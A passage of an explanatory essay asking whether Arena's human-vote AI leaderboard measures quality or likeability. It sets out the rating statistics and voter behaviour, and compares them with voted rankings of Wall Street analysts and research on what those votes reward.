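# Do Human-Vote AI Leaderboards Measure Quality or Likeability? A Comparison with Voted Rankings of Financial Analysts

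## What is being ranked, who votes, and what quality could mean

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. It is best known for ranking language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt on any subject and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can then vote for either answer, press "tie", or press "both are bad", according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote, and it then draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. Votes that people cast after learning the models' names do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

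Three of the four buttons only compare the two answers. A vote for the left answer means the visitor liked it more than the right one, but it may only be the less wrong of two wrong answers. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair, but few seem to do so, since conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the site's first nine months. A typical vote is therefore based on one question and one reading of two short texts. A statistical model turns these comparisons into one rating per AI model.

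### Arena's growth and its voters

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting votes in April 2023, when the site was called Chatbot Arena. The project became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast around 243,000 votes. By June 2026 the site had recorded more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors can also chat with a single model, which gives them nothing to vote on.

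In September 2025 Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with the site's users. Within eight months, according to Angelopoulos, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Constantin (2026) adds in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay according to how much they use, so this income is not guaranteed to recur. In October 2026 the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), a report on the investment site HedgeCo.Net. Some of the paying customers build the models that Arena ranks, which is a conflict of interest.

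Laboratories care about the votes of strangers on a website largely because the usual tests of language models have flaws, which Chiang and colleagues described. Most tests use a fixed list of questions with known answers. These questions are rarely open-ended, they can leak into the data on which companies train their models, and for many complex tasks nobody can establish a single right answer. Live votes on visitors' own prompts avoid the fixed list. LMArena estimated in 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh. A high rank also gives a laboratory a single number from an outside party that customers can understand without reading a technical report.

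Voters also have a small influence on which models reach the public. The Next Web (2026) reported that developers and laboratories consult the rankings before releases and product decisions. Laboratories enter unreleased models in battles under code names, and Arena had run more than 300 of these tests by April 2025.

Anyone can vote. Arena lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and it pays none of them. LMArena has argued that the votes are good because unpaid people vote out of interest, on questions they actually have, and because some are experts whom no data-labelling firm could hire. The argument has some merit, since people paid per click have a reason to click fast, and a programmer who pastes in broken code can run the repair to see if it works. But people also ask about things they do not know, and an interested voter may be no better than a bored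 one at spotting a wrong date or an invented source. The visitors also do not represent the world's population. In the early data, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language was below 2%.

### The analysts' poll

Finance has had a voted ranking, a ranking made from people's stated preferences, for more than fifty years. It ranks sell-side analysts, who work for brokers and investment banks. Each analyst follows a group of companies, forecasts their profits, and publishes recommendations to buy or sell their shares. The analysts' most important readers are the fund managers and analysts on the buy side, at the mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds that invest other people's money. Once a year, these readers vote on whose research they value most.

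Institutional Investor (2021), the magazine that runs the best-known of these polls, traces it to 1972, when two of its editors planned a story on the best analysts on Wall Street. The result was the first All-America Research Team, a list of 85 analysts across 26 industries, which the editors had pitched as a bit of fun. By 2021 the list covered 60 industry and macroeconomic sectors. Brett Hodess, head of Americas equity research at Bank of America, told the magazine that research departments had restructured around the poll and that banks had been willing to put money behind analysts who did well in it. He called the resulting fame "a shorthand way for people to understand who is adding value for clients". The magazine has an interest in exaggerating the poll's importance, but a research head at a large bank is well placed to know what banks pay for.

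Hodess's remark relies on an assumption that users of Arena's leaderboard also make, that a high rank in the vote reflects good work. But the two groups of voters judge in very different ways. A fund manager votes for a named person, often after months of reading that person's reports and taking their calls, and knows which bank employs them. An Arena visitor judges a single exchange with a system whose name is hidden. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker, so that a chatbot that introduces itself does not win votes because of its brand. Arena's voters therefore have far less information than fund managers, but are also less exposed to the influence of reputation.

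### Quality and likeability

Quality here means how correct and useful the work is, judged by something other than the vote. Likeability is whatever wins votes without making the work more correct or useful, such as polish, flattery or a familiar name. These definitions are hard to apply because the same feature of an answer can fit either one.

A poster about the site that Chiang and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference includes a sample battle. They label the losing answer as a wrong interpretation of the question and the winning one as correct and well organized. Nobody could tell from the vote alone whether the answer won for its correctness or its organization, though the distinction doesn't matter here because the same answer was better on both.

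Suppose someone asks two models what happens to savings that rise by 20% one year and fall by 20% the next. One model replies with a table showing plus 20% in year one, minus 20% in year two and a total change of zero. The other explains in a sentence that 100 grows to 120 and losing 20% of 120 leaves 96, so the saver has lost 4%. The table is wrong, but it is easier to read, and its tidy rows give a hurried reader the feeling that somebody has done the sum. If the last row had shown minus 4%, the table would have helped, because the reader could have checked each step at a glance. So layout counts as quality when it helps a reader understand or check a correct answer, and as likeability when it makes a wrong answer look sound. No one can tell which it is without first knowing the correct answer.

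For some prompts, quality and likeability are nearly the same. If a visitor asks for a birthday poem, the poem's quality depends almost entirely on whether the visitor likes it, so a vote is a sensible way to measure it. Votes are a problem as a measure of quality when an answer can please the visitor and still be false.

Arena has been fairly open about which of the two it set out to measure. LMArena wrote that its leaderboard was designed to show which models people "genuinely prefer", and the poster describes human satisfaction as the ultimate measure. Arena did not claim that the original leaderboard tested facts, so the complaint that it fails to do so has more force against the companies and customers who read a high rank as proof of a better model.

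### Three questions

A vote may not be a valid record of preference. People press the wrong button, vote without reading, or recognise a model by its habits and vote for the brand, and a script can vote many times over. A large number of votes corrects for careless errors that fall evenly on both sides, but not for errors that all favour the same side.

Voters can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one even when every vote is honest. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only A is right in 24% of battles, only B is right in 14%, and both are right or both are wrong in the remaining 62%. Suppose also that voters notice half of the differences in correctness and then vote for the right answer. That gives A 12% of all battles and B 7%. In the other 81%, voters notice no difference in correctness and choose by presentation.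 If they prefer B's presentation 60% of the time, B wins another 49% of all battles, for a total of about 56%.

With these figures, B needs a smaller edge than that, because it moves ahead once voters prefer its presentation in a little over 53% of the battles that presentation decides. If voters caught every difference in correctness, B would need a larger edge, but it could still lead by winning just over 58% of the battles in which both models were right or both were wrong. Small differences in presentation can therefore decide the order of models that are close in accuracy.

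Votes may become a worse guide to quality once people compete for them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistic that works well as an indicator tends to stop working when people make it their target. This can happen without cheating. A laboratory that notices voters favour tables can train its model to produce more of them and rise in the ranking with no gain in accuracy. But competition can also restore the link between votes and quality. If the makers of model A, the more accurate model, copy B's layout so that voters no longer prefer either style, A wins about 53% of battles and regains the lead. The outcome depends on whether competitors run out of ways to please voters, and whether their work on pleasing voters takes effort away from accuracy.

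### Checking the voters against later results

These questions are hard to settle on Arena alone because most battles end with the vote, and nobody checks later whether the advice worked. Analysts' work can be checked against share price movements and the profits that companies report on a schedule. Researchers can use these recorded results to compute a measured ranking and compare it with the voted one. They mostly use two measures.

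Forecast error is the gap between what an analyst predicted and what the company later reported. If an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.20 per share and the company reports $2.00, the error is $0.20, or 10% of the reported figure. That number means little without a comparison, since an airline's profits are harder to predict than a water utility's. If other analysts who covered the same company missed by $0.30 on average, this analyst's error was a third smaller. A fair comparison also accounts for when each forecast was published, because an analyst who publishes a week before the results has seen more news than one who published in the spring.

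Alpha measures an analyst's recommendations by the return they earn beyond what their risk would explain. Suppose the recommended shares return 12% in a year when the stock market returns 9% and safe government bills return 3%. Suppose also that these shares are riskier than average and tend to move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. An investor who takes that much risk should expect the safe 3% plus 1.2 times the market's 6-point advantage over bills, or 10.2%. The shares beat the market by 3 percentage points, but their alpha is only 1.8 points. More elaborate versions also subtract the returns that usually come with other traits, such as small company size, so the same recommendations can have different alphas under different models of risk.

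Luck is a much bigger problem for alpha than for forecast error. If the part of the portfolio's return that the market does not explain typically swings by 10 points from year to year, an investor would need about 120 years of results to distinguish a true alpha of 1.8 points from zero with the usual statistical confidence. Researchers therefore pool the recommendations of many analysts, so they can judge star analysts as a group far better than any one star. Because luck matters so much, a poor year for a top-ranked analyst is weak evidence that the voters chose badly.

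## How votes are turned into a ranking

Arena estimates one rating per AI model from all the battles together, using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It cannot rank models by looking up which one won each pairing, because most pairs have been compared rarely or never. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. That is an average of roughly 100 votes for each of about 91,000 possible pairs, but many older models were removed before their newer rivals were added. Counting each model's wins would also be misleading, because a model compared mostly with weak opponents would look better than an equally good one compared with strong opponents.

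### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model predicts the result of a battle from the difference between two ratings and nothing else. On Arena's scale the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is A's rating minus B's. If the ratings are equal, D is zero and each side has an even chance. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, as in the Elo system used in chess. Chiang and colleagues write the formula in natural logarithms, without the 400, and Arena describes the conversion to Elo-like numbers as purely cosmetic. Only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of them.

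| Gap in points | Example from the list of 22 November 2026 | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 (1,504) and Claude Fable 5.2 (1,502) | 50.3% |
| 13 | Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507) | 51.9% |
| 91 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (1,436) | 62.8% |
| 222 | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) and Granite 4.1 8B (1,305) | 78.2% |

A 100-point gap implies that the higher-rated model wins about 64% of battles. The top fifteen models on that list are within 34 points of each other, so the formula gives the first only about a 55% chance of beating the fifteenth.

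Arena uses the formula in reverse to find the ratings that best fit the votes. If two models meet 100 times and A wins 60, the best-fitting ratings are 70 points apart, because a 70-point lead implies a 60% win rate. With three or more models, usually no set of ratings matches every result. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 battles out of 100. The battles involving B imply that A is 141 points above C and should beat it 69% of the time, but the direct battles between A and C imply a lead of only 70 points. The best-fitting ratings put A 47 points above B and 94 above C, which implies win rates of about 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C, and 63% for A over C. These ratings reproduce each model's total wins (120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C) but not the result of any individual pairing.

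A computer searches for the ratings under which the recorded votes would have been most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Arena originally published Elo scores, which change after every vote and so depend on the order of the votes. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of an AI model doesn't change. Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all the votes at once because it gives better estimates. University of Michigan researchers tested four ranking methods and found that the method and its implementation can change the outcome even when the votes are the same, according to the university's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025).

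### What happens to ties

The basic formula doesn't allow for ties. A copy of Arena's older code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and software, handles them by entering every battle twice. A win becomes two wins, while a "tie" or "both are bad" vote becomes one win for each model. Either of those votes therefore counts as half a win for each model, and the percentages in the table are expected scores that include these half wins.

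Many votes don't pick a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 18.7% of votes in Arena's records from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". At those rates, a model with a 13-point lead over another wins about 34 of every 100 battles between them, loses 30 and draws 36.

Scoring a tie as half a win for each model treats the two as equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties mostly don't mean this, and that the difficulty and subjectivity of the question are better predictors of a tie. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris. The tie pulls their ratings together, even though the question couldn't show which model was better. Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for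 Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, instead build ties into the formula as a possible outcome.

The treatment of ties seems to matter little for the ranking as a whole. When Chen and colleagues dropped all undecided votes and refitted the ratings, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones. But the models' ratings span hundreds of points, so the correlation would hardly change if two neighbours at the top swapped places.

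The half-win rule also ignores how good the answers were. A tie between two excellent answers has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two useless ones.

### How certain a rank is

Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so Arena calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rating 95 times in 100. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, printed these ranges for the week ending 6 September. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 ± 5, and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1,505 ± 4. Their ranges mostly overlapped, so the votes did not show which was better. A version of Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,494 ± 4, a range entirely below Fable 5's.

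Smaller leads take far more votes to confirm. If two models met only each other and every battle had a winner, they would need about 116,000 battles to shrink the margin of error to the size of a 2-point lead. A 13-point lead would take about 2,700 battles, and a 100-point lead fewer than 50.

Chiang and colleagues originally gave each model the best rank that its interval allowed, so several models could share first place. In November 2025 Arena began giving every model its own rank, based on the score alone, together with a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. Claude Fable 5.1 had just entered the September list in third place with 1,504 ± 11, from only 2,906 votes. By this rule its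 spread ran from first to at least tenth, so its third place was very uncertain.

The rule is cautious. Suppose two models are 8 points apart and their scores have independent errors of ± 5 points. Their ranges overlap, but the margin of error for the difference is only about 7 points, so the votes do favour the higher-scoring model.

### Which models meet

Arena chooses which models to pair using a rule, described by Chiang and colleagues, that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. Other things being equal, a pair with 100 comparisons is about 30 times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 1,000. The rule also favours closely matched models, whose results are the hardest to predict.

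Because the Bradley–Terry formula is only an approximation, the choice of opponents can affect the ratings themselves as well as their precision. In the example with A, B and C, the gap between A and C would shrink from 94 points towards 70 if most of the votes came from direct battles between the two. Arena therefore gives less weight to battles between pairs that meet often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an improved version of this weighting in July 2025, which widened the intervals and produced more ties.

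Arena also filters the votes before it fits the ratings. It limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes around 10% of votes. Since September 2025, it has also excluded voters whose choices look arbitrary.

Arena corrects for other distortions by adding terms to the formula. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these votes the left-hand answer had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each advantage to estimate its size and keep it out of the ratings. Arena's corrections for length and formatting work the same way, but its factuality scores add information that the votes do not contain.

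### One rating for every task and every voter

Giving each model a single rating treats merit as one-dimensional. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the ratings imply that A beats C even more often. Three models that each usually beat the next in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, would get equal ratings, and the list would not show that every battle between them had a clear favourite.

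The gap between two models on Arena can depend on the task. About a third of the votes on the November list concern software and IT, and Arena calculates separate ratings from them. On the overall list, Gemini 4 Carbon leads MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a much cheaper model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, by 46 points, which gives it an expected win rate of about 57%. On software prompts, the lead is only 20 points, or about 53%. A programmer who relied on the overall list would overestimate the benefit of paying more for Gemini.

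To give each model a single rating, Arena also has to assume that it can pool its voters. Suppose 60% of voters are beginners, who prefer model A in 70% of battles, and 40% are specialists, who prefer model B in 80%. Overall, A wins half the time, so the two models get the same rating, although neither group thinks they are equal. If beginners then grow to 70% of voters, A's win rate rises to 55% and its rating moves 35 points ahead of B's, even though neither the models nor anyone's tastes have changed.

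Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula need not be exactly right, and they calculate intervals that remain valid when it is wrong. Those intervals show how precisely Arena has measured an average over many tasks and voters, but not whether that average suits a particular user.

### The All-America score

From 2001 to 2014, the analysts' poll weighted each buy-side vote by the assets that the voter's firm managed (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019, *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?*). These weighted votes gave each analyst a composite score, typically between 0 and 40. The three highest scores in each industry earned first, second and third place on the All-America Research Team. Analysts whose scores came within 35% of third place were runners-up, so if third place had 20 points, a runner-up needed at least 13. An industry could have more than fifty analysts, and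 most received no title.

Analysts often won or missed a title by a tiny margin. On average, the third-placed analyst scored only 1.57 points more than the best runner-up. Jung and colleagues consider the two groups so similar that they compare them as a natural experiment on the effects of becoming a star.

Weighting votes can reverse a result. Suppose one fund company with $600 billion in assets votes for analyst P, and six companies with $50 billion each vote for analyst Q. Q would win six to one if every vote counted equally, but P wins 600 to 300 when votes count in proportion to assets.

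In 2019 the poll switched to weighting votes by the commissions each firm pays brokers for trading shares. If the large company in the example trades little and pays $2 million, while each small one trades often and pays $1 million, Q now wins by 6 to 2. The change had much less effect on the actual ranking of brokers. Institutional Investor's *All-America Research Providers* compared four ways of counting the 2019 votes, and JPMorgan came first and Bank of America second in all of them. Under the original method, Bank of America tied for second with Citi, which the new method put third.

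Extel, which now runs the poll, still weights votes by commissions. For the ranking it published in October 2025, it collected votes from 4,430 people at 1,705 firms and combined each firm's commissions with the average rating its voters gave, according to Bank of America's *BofA Global Research Awards Information* (2026). *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research* (DeLuca, 2025), an article published by Extel, argues that commissions better reflect how fund managers value and reward research. Weighting by commissions is a sensible way to measure an analyst's commercial importance, but a firm that pays more commission is not necessarily a better judge of forecasts, and the formula does not include forecast accuracy.

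The same poll can produce different winners depending on how the results are counted. DeLuca reports that J.P. Morgan came first among brokers in 2025 and Evercore ISI fourth. Evercore ISI announced that it had come first for the fourth year running, using a count that gives more weight to its analysts' top scores.

Some people have more influence on Arena's ranking because they vote more often. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the total. Arena does not weight votes by wealth, whereas the analysts' poll gives more influence to firms that spend a lot.

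### When voters become harder to please

Voters in these polls also make different kinds of judgement. A fund manager who gives an analyst four out of five compares that analyst with a standard, and standards can change. Such changes may not affect the order much within one year's poll, because harsher scoring lowers everyone's score. Arena voters also apply a standard when they choose "both are bad", and Arena's records can be used to measure how that standard changes.

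Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. Each model was either a dated version that its maker had promised not to change or one with fixed, public weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years directly. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

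The rise barely changed when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions explain little of it. New voters do not explain it either, since the share rose by 1.90 points a month among voters who stayed for at least a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, presumably because they had already used better AI elsewhere. The study cannot show whether voters expected more or read more carefully.

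Meanwhile the models on the site improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023. But voters also came to expect more, and they rejected both answers in 20.6% of all battles in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model won about two-thirds of decisive votes, with no trend over time. Its share had fallen during 2023, when there were few votes, so the evidence for stability covers less than eight months.

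When voters raise their standards, they can reject both answers more often without changing the stronger model's share of the remaining wins. Suppose a voter rates one answer 6 out of 10 and the other 5. If the voter's minimum standard is 4, the first answer wins. If the standard rises to 7, the voter rejects both. No standard makes the second answer win. The stronger model's share could still change if a higher standard removed a larger fraction of its wins than of its rival's. Suppose a model wins 40 battles and loses 20. If the new standard removes 6 wins and 3 losses, the model still wins two-thirds of the remaining battles. If it removes 9 wins and no losses, the model's share falls to 61%. The 2024 votes resemble the first case, in which wins and losses fall by the same proportion.

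Rising standards can still make models look more alike through the half-win rule. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes and 36% of battles are undecided, it scores about 61%, which corresponds to a lead of 75 points. If undecided battles rise to 50% and its share of decisive votes stays the same, its score falls to 58% and its lead to 58 points, though it still ranks higher.

Chen and colleagues corrected the "both are bad" figures by using the unchanged models as a reference. Suppose voters reject both answers in 18% of a model's battles in January and 26% in June. If the rate also rises by 8 points for pairs of unchanged models that do not include this one, the increase comes from a change in the voters, not in the model. If the rate for those pairs rises by only 3 points, the other 5 points need another explanation, such as a decline in the model.

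Chen and colleagues tested the correction on 18 models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, though four models still had a significant upward or downward trend. The correction can also hide a real decline in how well a model serves people. If they need more from AI now than they did in 2023, an unchanged model does serve them less well. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the raw and corrected figures side by side.

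A stable ranking is not necessarily correct, because voters who always favour a tidy layout will produce the same order every month. The study could not have detected such a bias, because its "stronger" model is the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating, which is calculated from the votes themselves. In the earlier example, a model that is right 70% of the time wins 56% of its battles against one that is right 80% of the time. It would lead by about 42 points in every month's list, and more votes would only narrow the margin of error around that lead.

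## What fund managers reward when they vote for analysts

In the 1990s, Institutional Investor asked fund managers to name the analysts who "have been the most helpful to them and their institution" in researching US shares over the past year, as quoted in *What Drives Sell-Side Analyst Compensation at High-Status Investment Banks?* (Groysberg, Healy and Maber, 2011). It does not ask them which analysts made the most accurate forecasts. An analyst can help in ways that no forecast records, such as explaining how an industry sets its prices or getting a client a meeting with a chief executive.

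### The criteria voters report

The magazine has also surveyed voters about what they value in an analyst. Jung and colleagues, citing a 2011 paper by Mark Bradshaw, report that voters most value industry knowledge, professionalism, accessibility, access to company management and special services. Voters rank written reports, stock recommendations and earnings forecasts lower. Based on the magazine's October issues, *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2013) places forecast accuracy and stock picking near the bottom of about a dozen criteria, and responsiveness near the top. The order changes a good deal from year to year, but industry knowledge came first throughout a decade of surveys, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts.

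In *The 2000 All-America Research Team* (2000), the magazine mentions industry knowledge, "dazzling client service", shrewd market calls and access to companies as reasons investors reward analysts. In *2015 All-America Research Team Voters Share Their Views* (2015), one voter praised an analyst nicknamed "Gumby" for bending over backward for clients. Another admired an airline analyst whom the voter could not imagine covering anything else.

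These lists show what voters say matters, which may differ from what decides their votes. Even a fund manager who cares a lot about accuracy can't use it to choose between analysts in an industry who all forecast about equally well. Voters may also leave out reasons that they don't notice or would rather not admit. *Beauty premium?*, a study of 1,135 US analysts, tested whether looks were one such reason. After adjusting for performance, it found that an analyst's looks had no effect on the vote on average. Looks did help in sectors where fund managers knew much less than the analysts about how well the analysts had performed, and good-looking women were less likely to become stars. So most of these voters seem to resist one obvious form of likeability, but less so when they have little other information.

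### Why a fund may care little about an analyst's forecasts

A large fund employs its own analysts, who build models of a company's profits. They need facts and explanations to put into those models, and another analyst's profit forecast adds little. A published forecast goes to every client of the broker, so the share price soon reflects any new information in it. A phone call with the broker's analyst about the fund's own question gives the fund information that its competitors may not have. Fang and Yasuda interpret the high rank of responsiveness as a sign that voters value what analysts tell them privately more than what analysts publish.

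Large clients also often hear an analyst's views before publication. Fang and Yasuda note that a Nasdaq rule barred brokers from trading on their own account ahead of a research report, but did not stop them from telling selected clients about the report early. The big funds that get these early updates also dominate the voting.

Even a fund that uses analysts' forecasts may have good reason to prefer the less accurate analyst. An analyst who always forecasts earnings 6 cents per share too low has twice the forecast error of one who misses by 3 cents, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But a client who has noticed the first analyst's pattern can add 6 cents and get the right answer every time. The client can't correct the second analyst's forecasts this way, because the direction of the error keeps changing. Hilary and Hsu (2013) found in *Analyst Forecast Consistency* that analysts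 with consistent errors move share prices more, and that consistency matters more for this than accuracy does. Consistent analysts were also more likely to become stars and less likely to be demoted. Consistency was a larger advantage, and accuracy a smaller one, where institutional investors had a greater presence.

Hilary and Hsu's result also matters for how we read the measured rankings that researchers use to judge the poll. A ranking by forecast error would place the second analyst above the first, although the first gives a professional reader more useful information. When the poll disagrees with such a ranking, the voters may be right. Most private investors, however, would not know to add the 6 cents to the first analyst's forecasts.

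An analyst can help the fund managers who vote while misleading other investors. In *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022) studied a star-analyst competition in China. They looked for cases in which an analyst publicly recommended a share while a fund manager connected to that analyst was selling it. The more often this happened, the more likely the manager was to vote for the analyst. They conclude that the analysts blur their public advice to make the more precise information they give privately worth more. They infer the private advice from trades and votes, and a manager can sell a recommended share for other reasons. If they are right, a voter could honestly call an analyst very helpful even though the analyst's public recommendations misled the people who followed them.

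### Broker votes and analysts' pay

Fund companies also hold their own votes on research providers, known as broker votes. According to S&P Global (2023), a financial data company, employees who use brokers' services rate the providers, though some firms let only the investment team vote. The services include research reports, analysts' models, and meetings with companies. The firm uses the results to decide how much to pay each provider, and its trading desk directs business to brokers accordingly. An analyst who does well in these votes therefore earns money for the bank, whether clients valued the analyst's forecasts or phone calls.

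Groysberg and colleagues obtained confidential pay records from a leading Wall Street bank to see which achievements by analysts the bank rewarded. Their main sample has 401 analyst-years from 1994 to 2005, where one analyst employed for five years counts as five. They compared analysts with each other, adjusting for differences such as experience and the size of the companies covered. They also compared each analyst's pay across years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in talent.

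| Achievement | Difference in pay between analysts | Difference for the same analyst over time |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the All-America Research Team, including runners-up | 61% | 16% |
| Place on the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of top stock pickers | 23% | 11% |
| Each $1 million in share-issue fees from companies covered | 7% | 6% |
| More accurate earnings forecasts | None detected | None detected |

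If an unranked analyst earned $500,000, an otherwise similar star would earn about $805,000 at the 61% gap. Some of that gap probably reflects ability, since it shrinks to 16% when the same analyst gains or loses a title. The 16% may leave out the extra pay of analysts who stay on the list for years, because it only measures the effect of changes in status. About 70% of stars kept their place from one year to the next, compared with around 20% of the newspaper's stock pickers.

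Analysts' pay seems to depend on votes rather than fame. For 1996 to 2002, Groysberg and colleagues also had each analyst's vote count in the magazine's poll. Going from no votes to a title raised pay by 63%. Going from no votes to at least five without winning a title raised it by 46%, even though the magazine never printed these analysts' names. Once the comparison included the number of votes, the title itself made no detectable difference to pay. The magazine's voters and the bank's own clients also liked the same analysts. In the bank's internal records for 2005, eight of the ten analysts with the most client votes had a title, and none of the ten with the fewest did.

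Groysberg and colleagues found no link, however, between pay and forecast accuracy, which they measured by ranking each analyst's forecasts against those of everyone else who covered the same company. They still found none when they tried several other measures and extended the data to 18 years. The bank's analysts differed in accuracy about as much as analysts in general do, so the result is not simply due to the bank having hired people who all forecast equally well. When the researchers asked the research director why the bank did not track accuracy, the director replied that it was not "any kind of acid test" of insight. The director considered analysts good if clients used and paid for their services, even if their forecasts were wrong.

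By the bank's count, its analysts held an average of 140 one-to-one meetings with buy-side clients in 2005, or nearly three a week. These meetings take time that analysts could spend on forecasts, so tying their pay to votes may leave them less time to make those forecasts accurate.

Analysts who moved to a lower-status firm or left the profession had made larger forecast errors than others covering the same shares. Groysberg and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects whether analysts keep their jobs but not how large their bonuses are. A bank can therefore require a minimum standard of accuracy even though its best-paid analysts are no more accurate than the rest.

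Results from one prestigious bank may not apply to every broker, and Groysberg and colleagues doubt that theirs apply to small firms with few stars. But they found similar patterns in 240 analyst-years from a second large bank, and research directors at eleven banks described similar ways of setting bonuses. Lawrence Brown and colleagues surveyed and interviewed analysts for a 2015 paper, and Jung and colleagues cite the answers as further evidence that employers do not pay or promote analysts for accuracy. The analysts considered broker votes more important for their careers than the magazine's ranking, but valued the ranking too. One said that it greatly improved access to company executives, which voters reward.

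### Good calls, blunders and optimism

Voters may pay more attention to results than their stated criteria suggest. Gil Aharoni and colleagues find that analysts tend to become stars by making profitable recommendations and few blunders. Once they are stars, voters continue to reward their good calls but largely overlook their bad ones. Voters have a practical reason to be lenient, because a star who feared losing votes over every mistake would publish only the safest ideas, and clients want to hear riskier ones too.

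Ignoring bad calls can change which analyst wins. If one analyst makes nine good calls and six bad ones, and another makes five good calls and no bad ones, a voter who subtracts the bad calls prefers the second analyst by five to three, while a voter who ignores them prefers the first by nine to five. Star analysts who know that voters will ignore their mistakes have a reason to make more calls and bolder ones.

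Jung and colleagues found that analysts who had narrowly won a top-three place later made bolder, more frequent, more optimistic and less accurate earnings forecasts than those who had narrowly missed one. One possible explanation is that voters forgive inaccurate forecasts. Another is that analysts' forecasts move share prices more once they become stars, and optimistic forecasts bring in more trading commissions because any investor can buy a share but usually only its owners can sell it.

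Competing for votes may also make forecasts worse, even before the vote. The Chinese magazine *New Fortune* suspended its star-analyst contest one year. *Star Analysts’ Voting in Emerging Market* reports that analysts' earnings forecasts then became less optimistic and more accurate. The improvement was greater among analysts at small brokers and those with less experience of being stars, who may have depended most on the contest for recognition. The study attributes the change to less pressure from funds. A fund that already owns a company's shares gains nothing from a gloomy forecast, so an analyst who needs its vote may hesitate to publish one. Other things may have changed that year, so one suspension is not conclusive, but it is more direct evidence than comparing stars with other analysts.

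### Misjudging accuracy and never being asked about it

The magazine asks All-America voters which analysts were helpful, so a vote for a weaker forecaster is not a misjudgement of accuracy. Voters might know exactly whose forecasts were closest and still choose the analyst who returned their calls. Their choice can be a sound judgement of service, and an analyst who knows an industry well enough to win the vote may also forecast well.

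The two problems need different remedies. Showing voters each analyst's forecasting record would help if they were trying to judge accuracy but lacked the information. It would help much less if they were voting on helpfulness, because voters who make their own forecasts could see the record and reasonably vote as before. Someone who wants to know which analyst forecasts best needs to ask voters that directly or compare the forecasts with the results.

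## Whether voted star analysts perform better

Fund managers vote for the analysts who help them most, and those analysts may also be better forecasters and stock pickers. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested this by comparing members of the All-America Research Team with other analysts. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

### The popularity-contest finding

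Emery and Li (2009) reached the harshest verdict in *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* They used data from 1993 to 2005 to study the All-America poll and the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of top analysts, which is a measured ranking. The data covered 5,941 analysts, according to a summary by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong.

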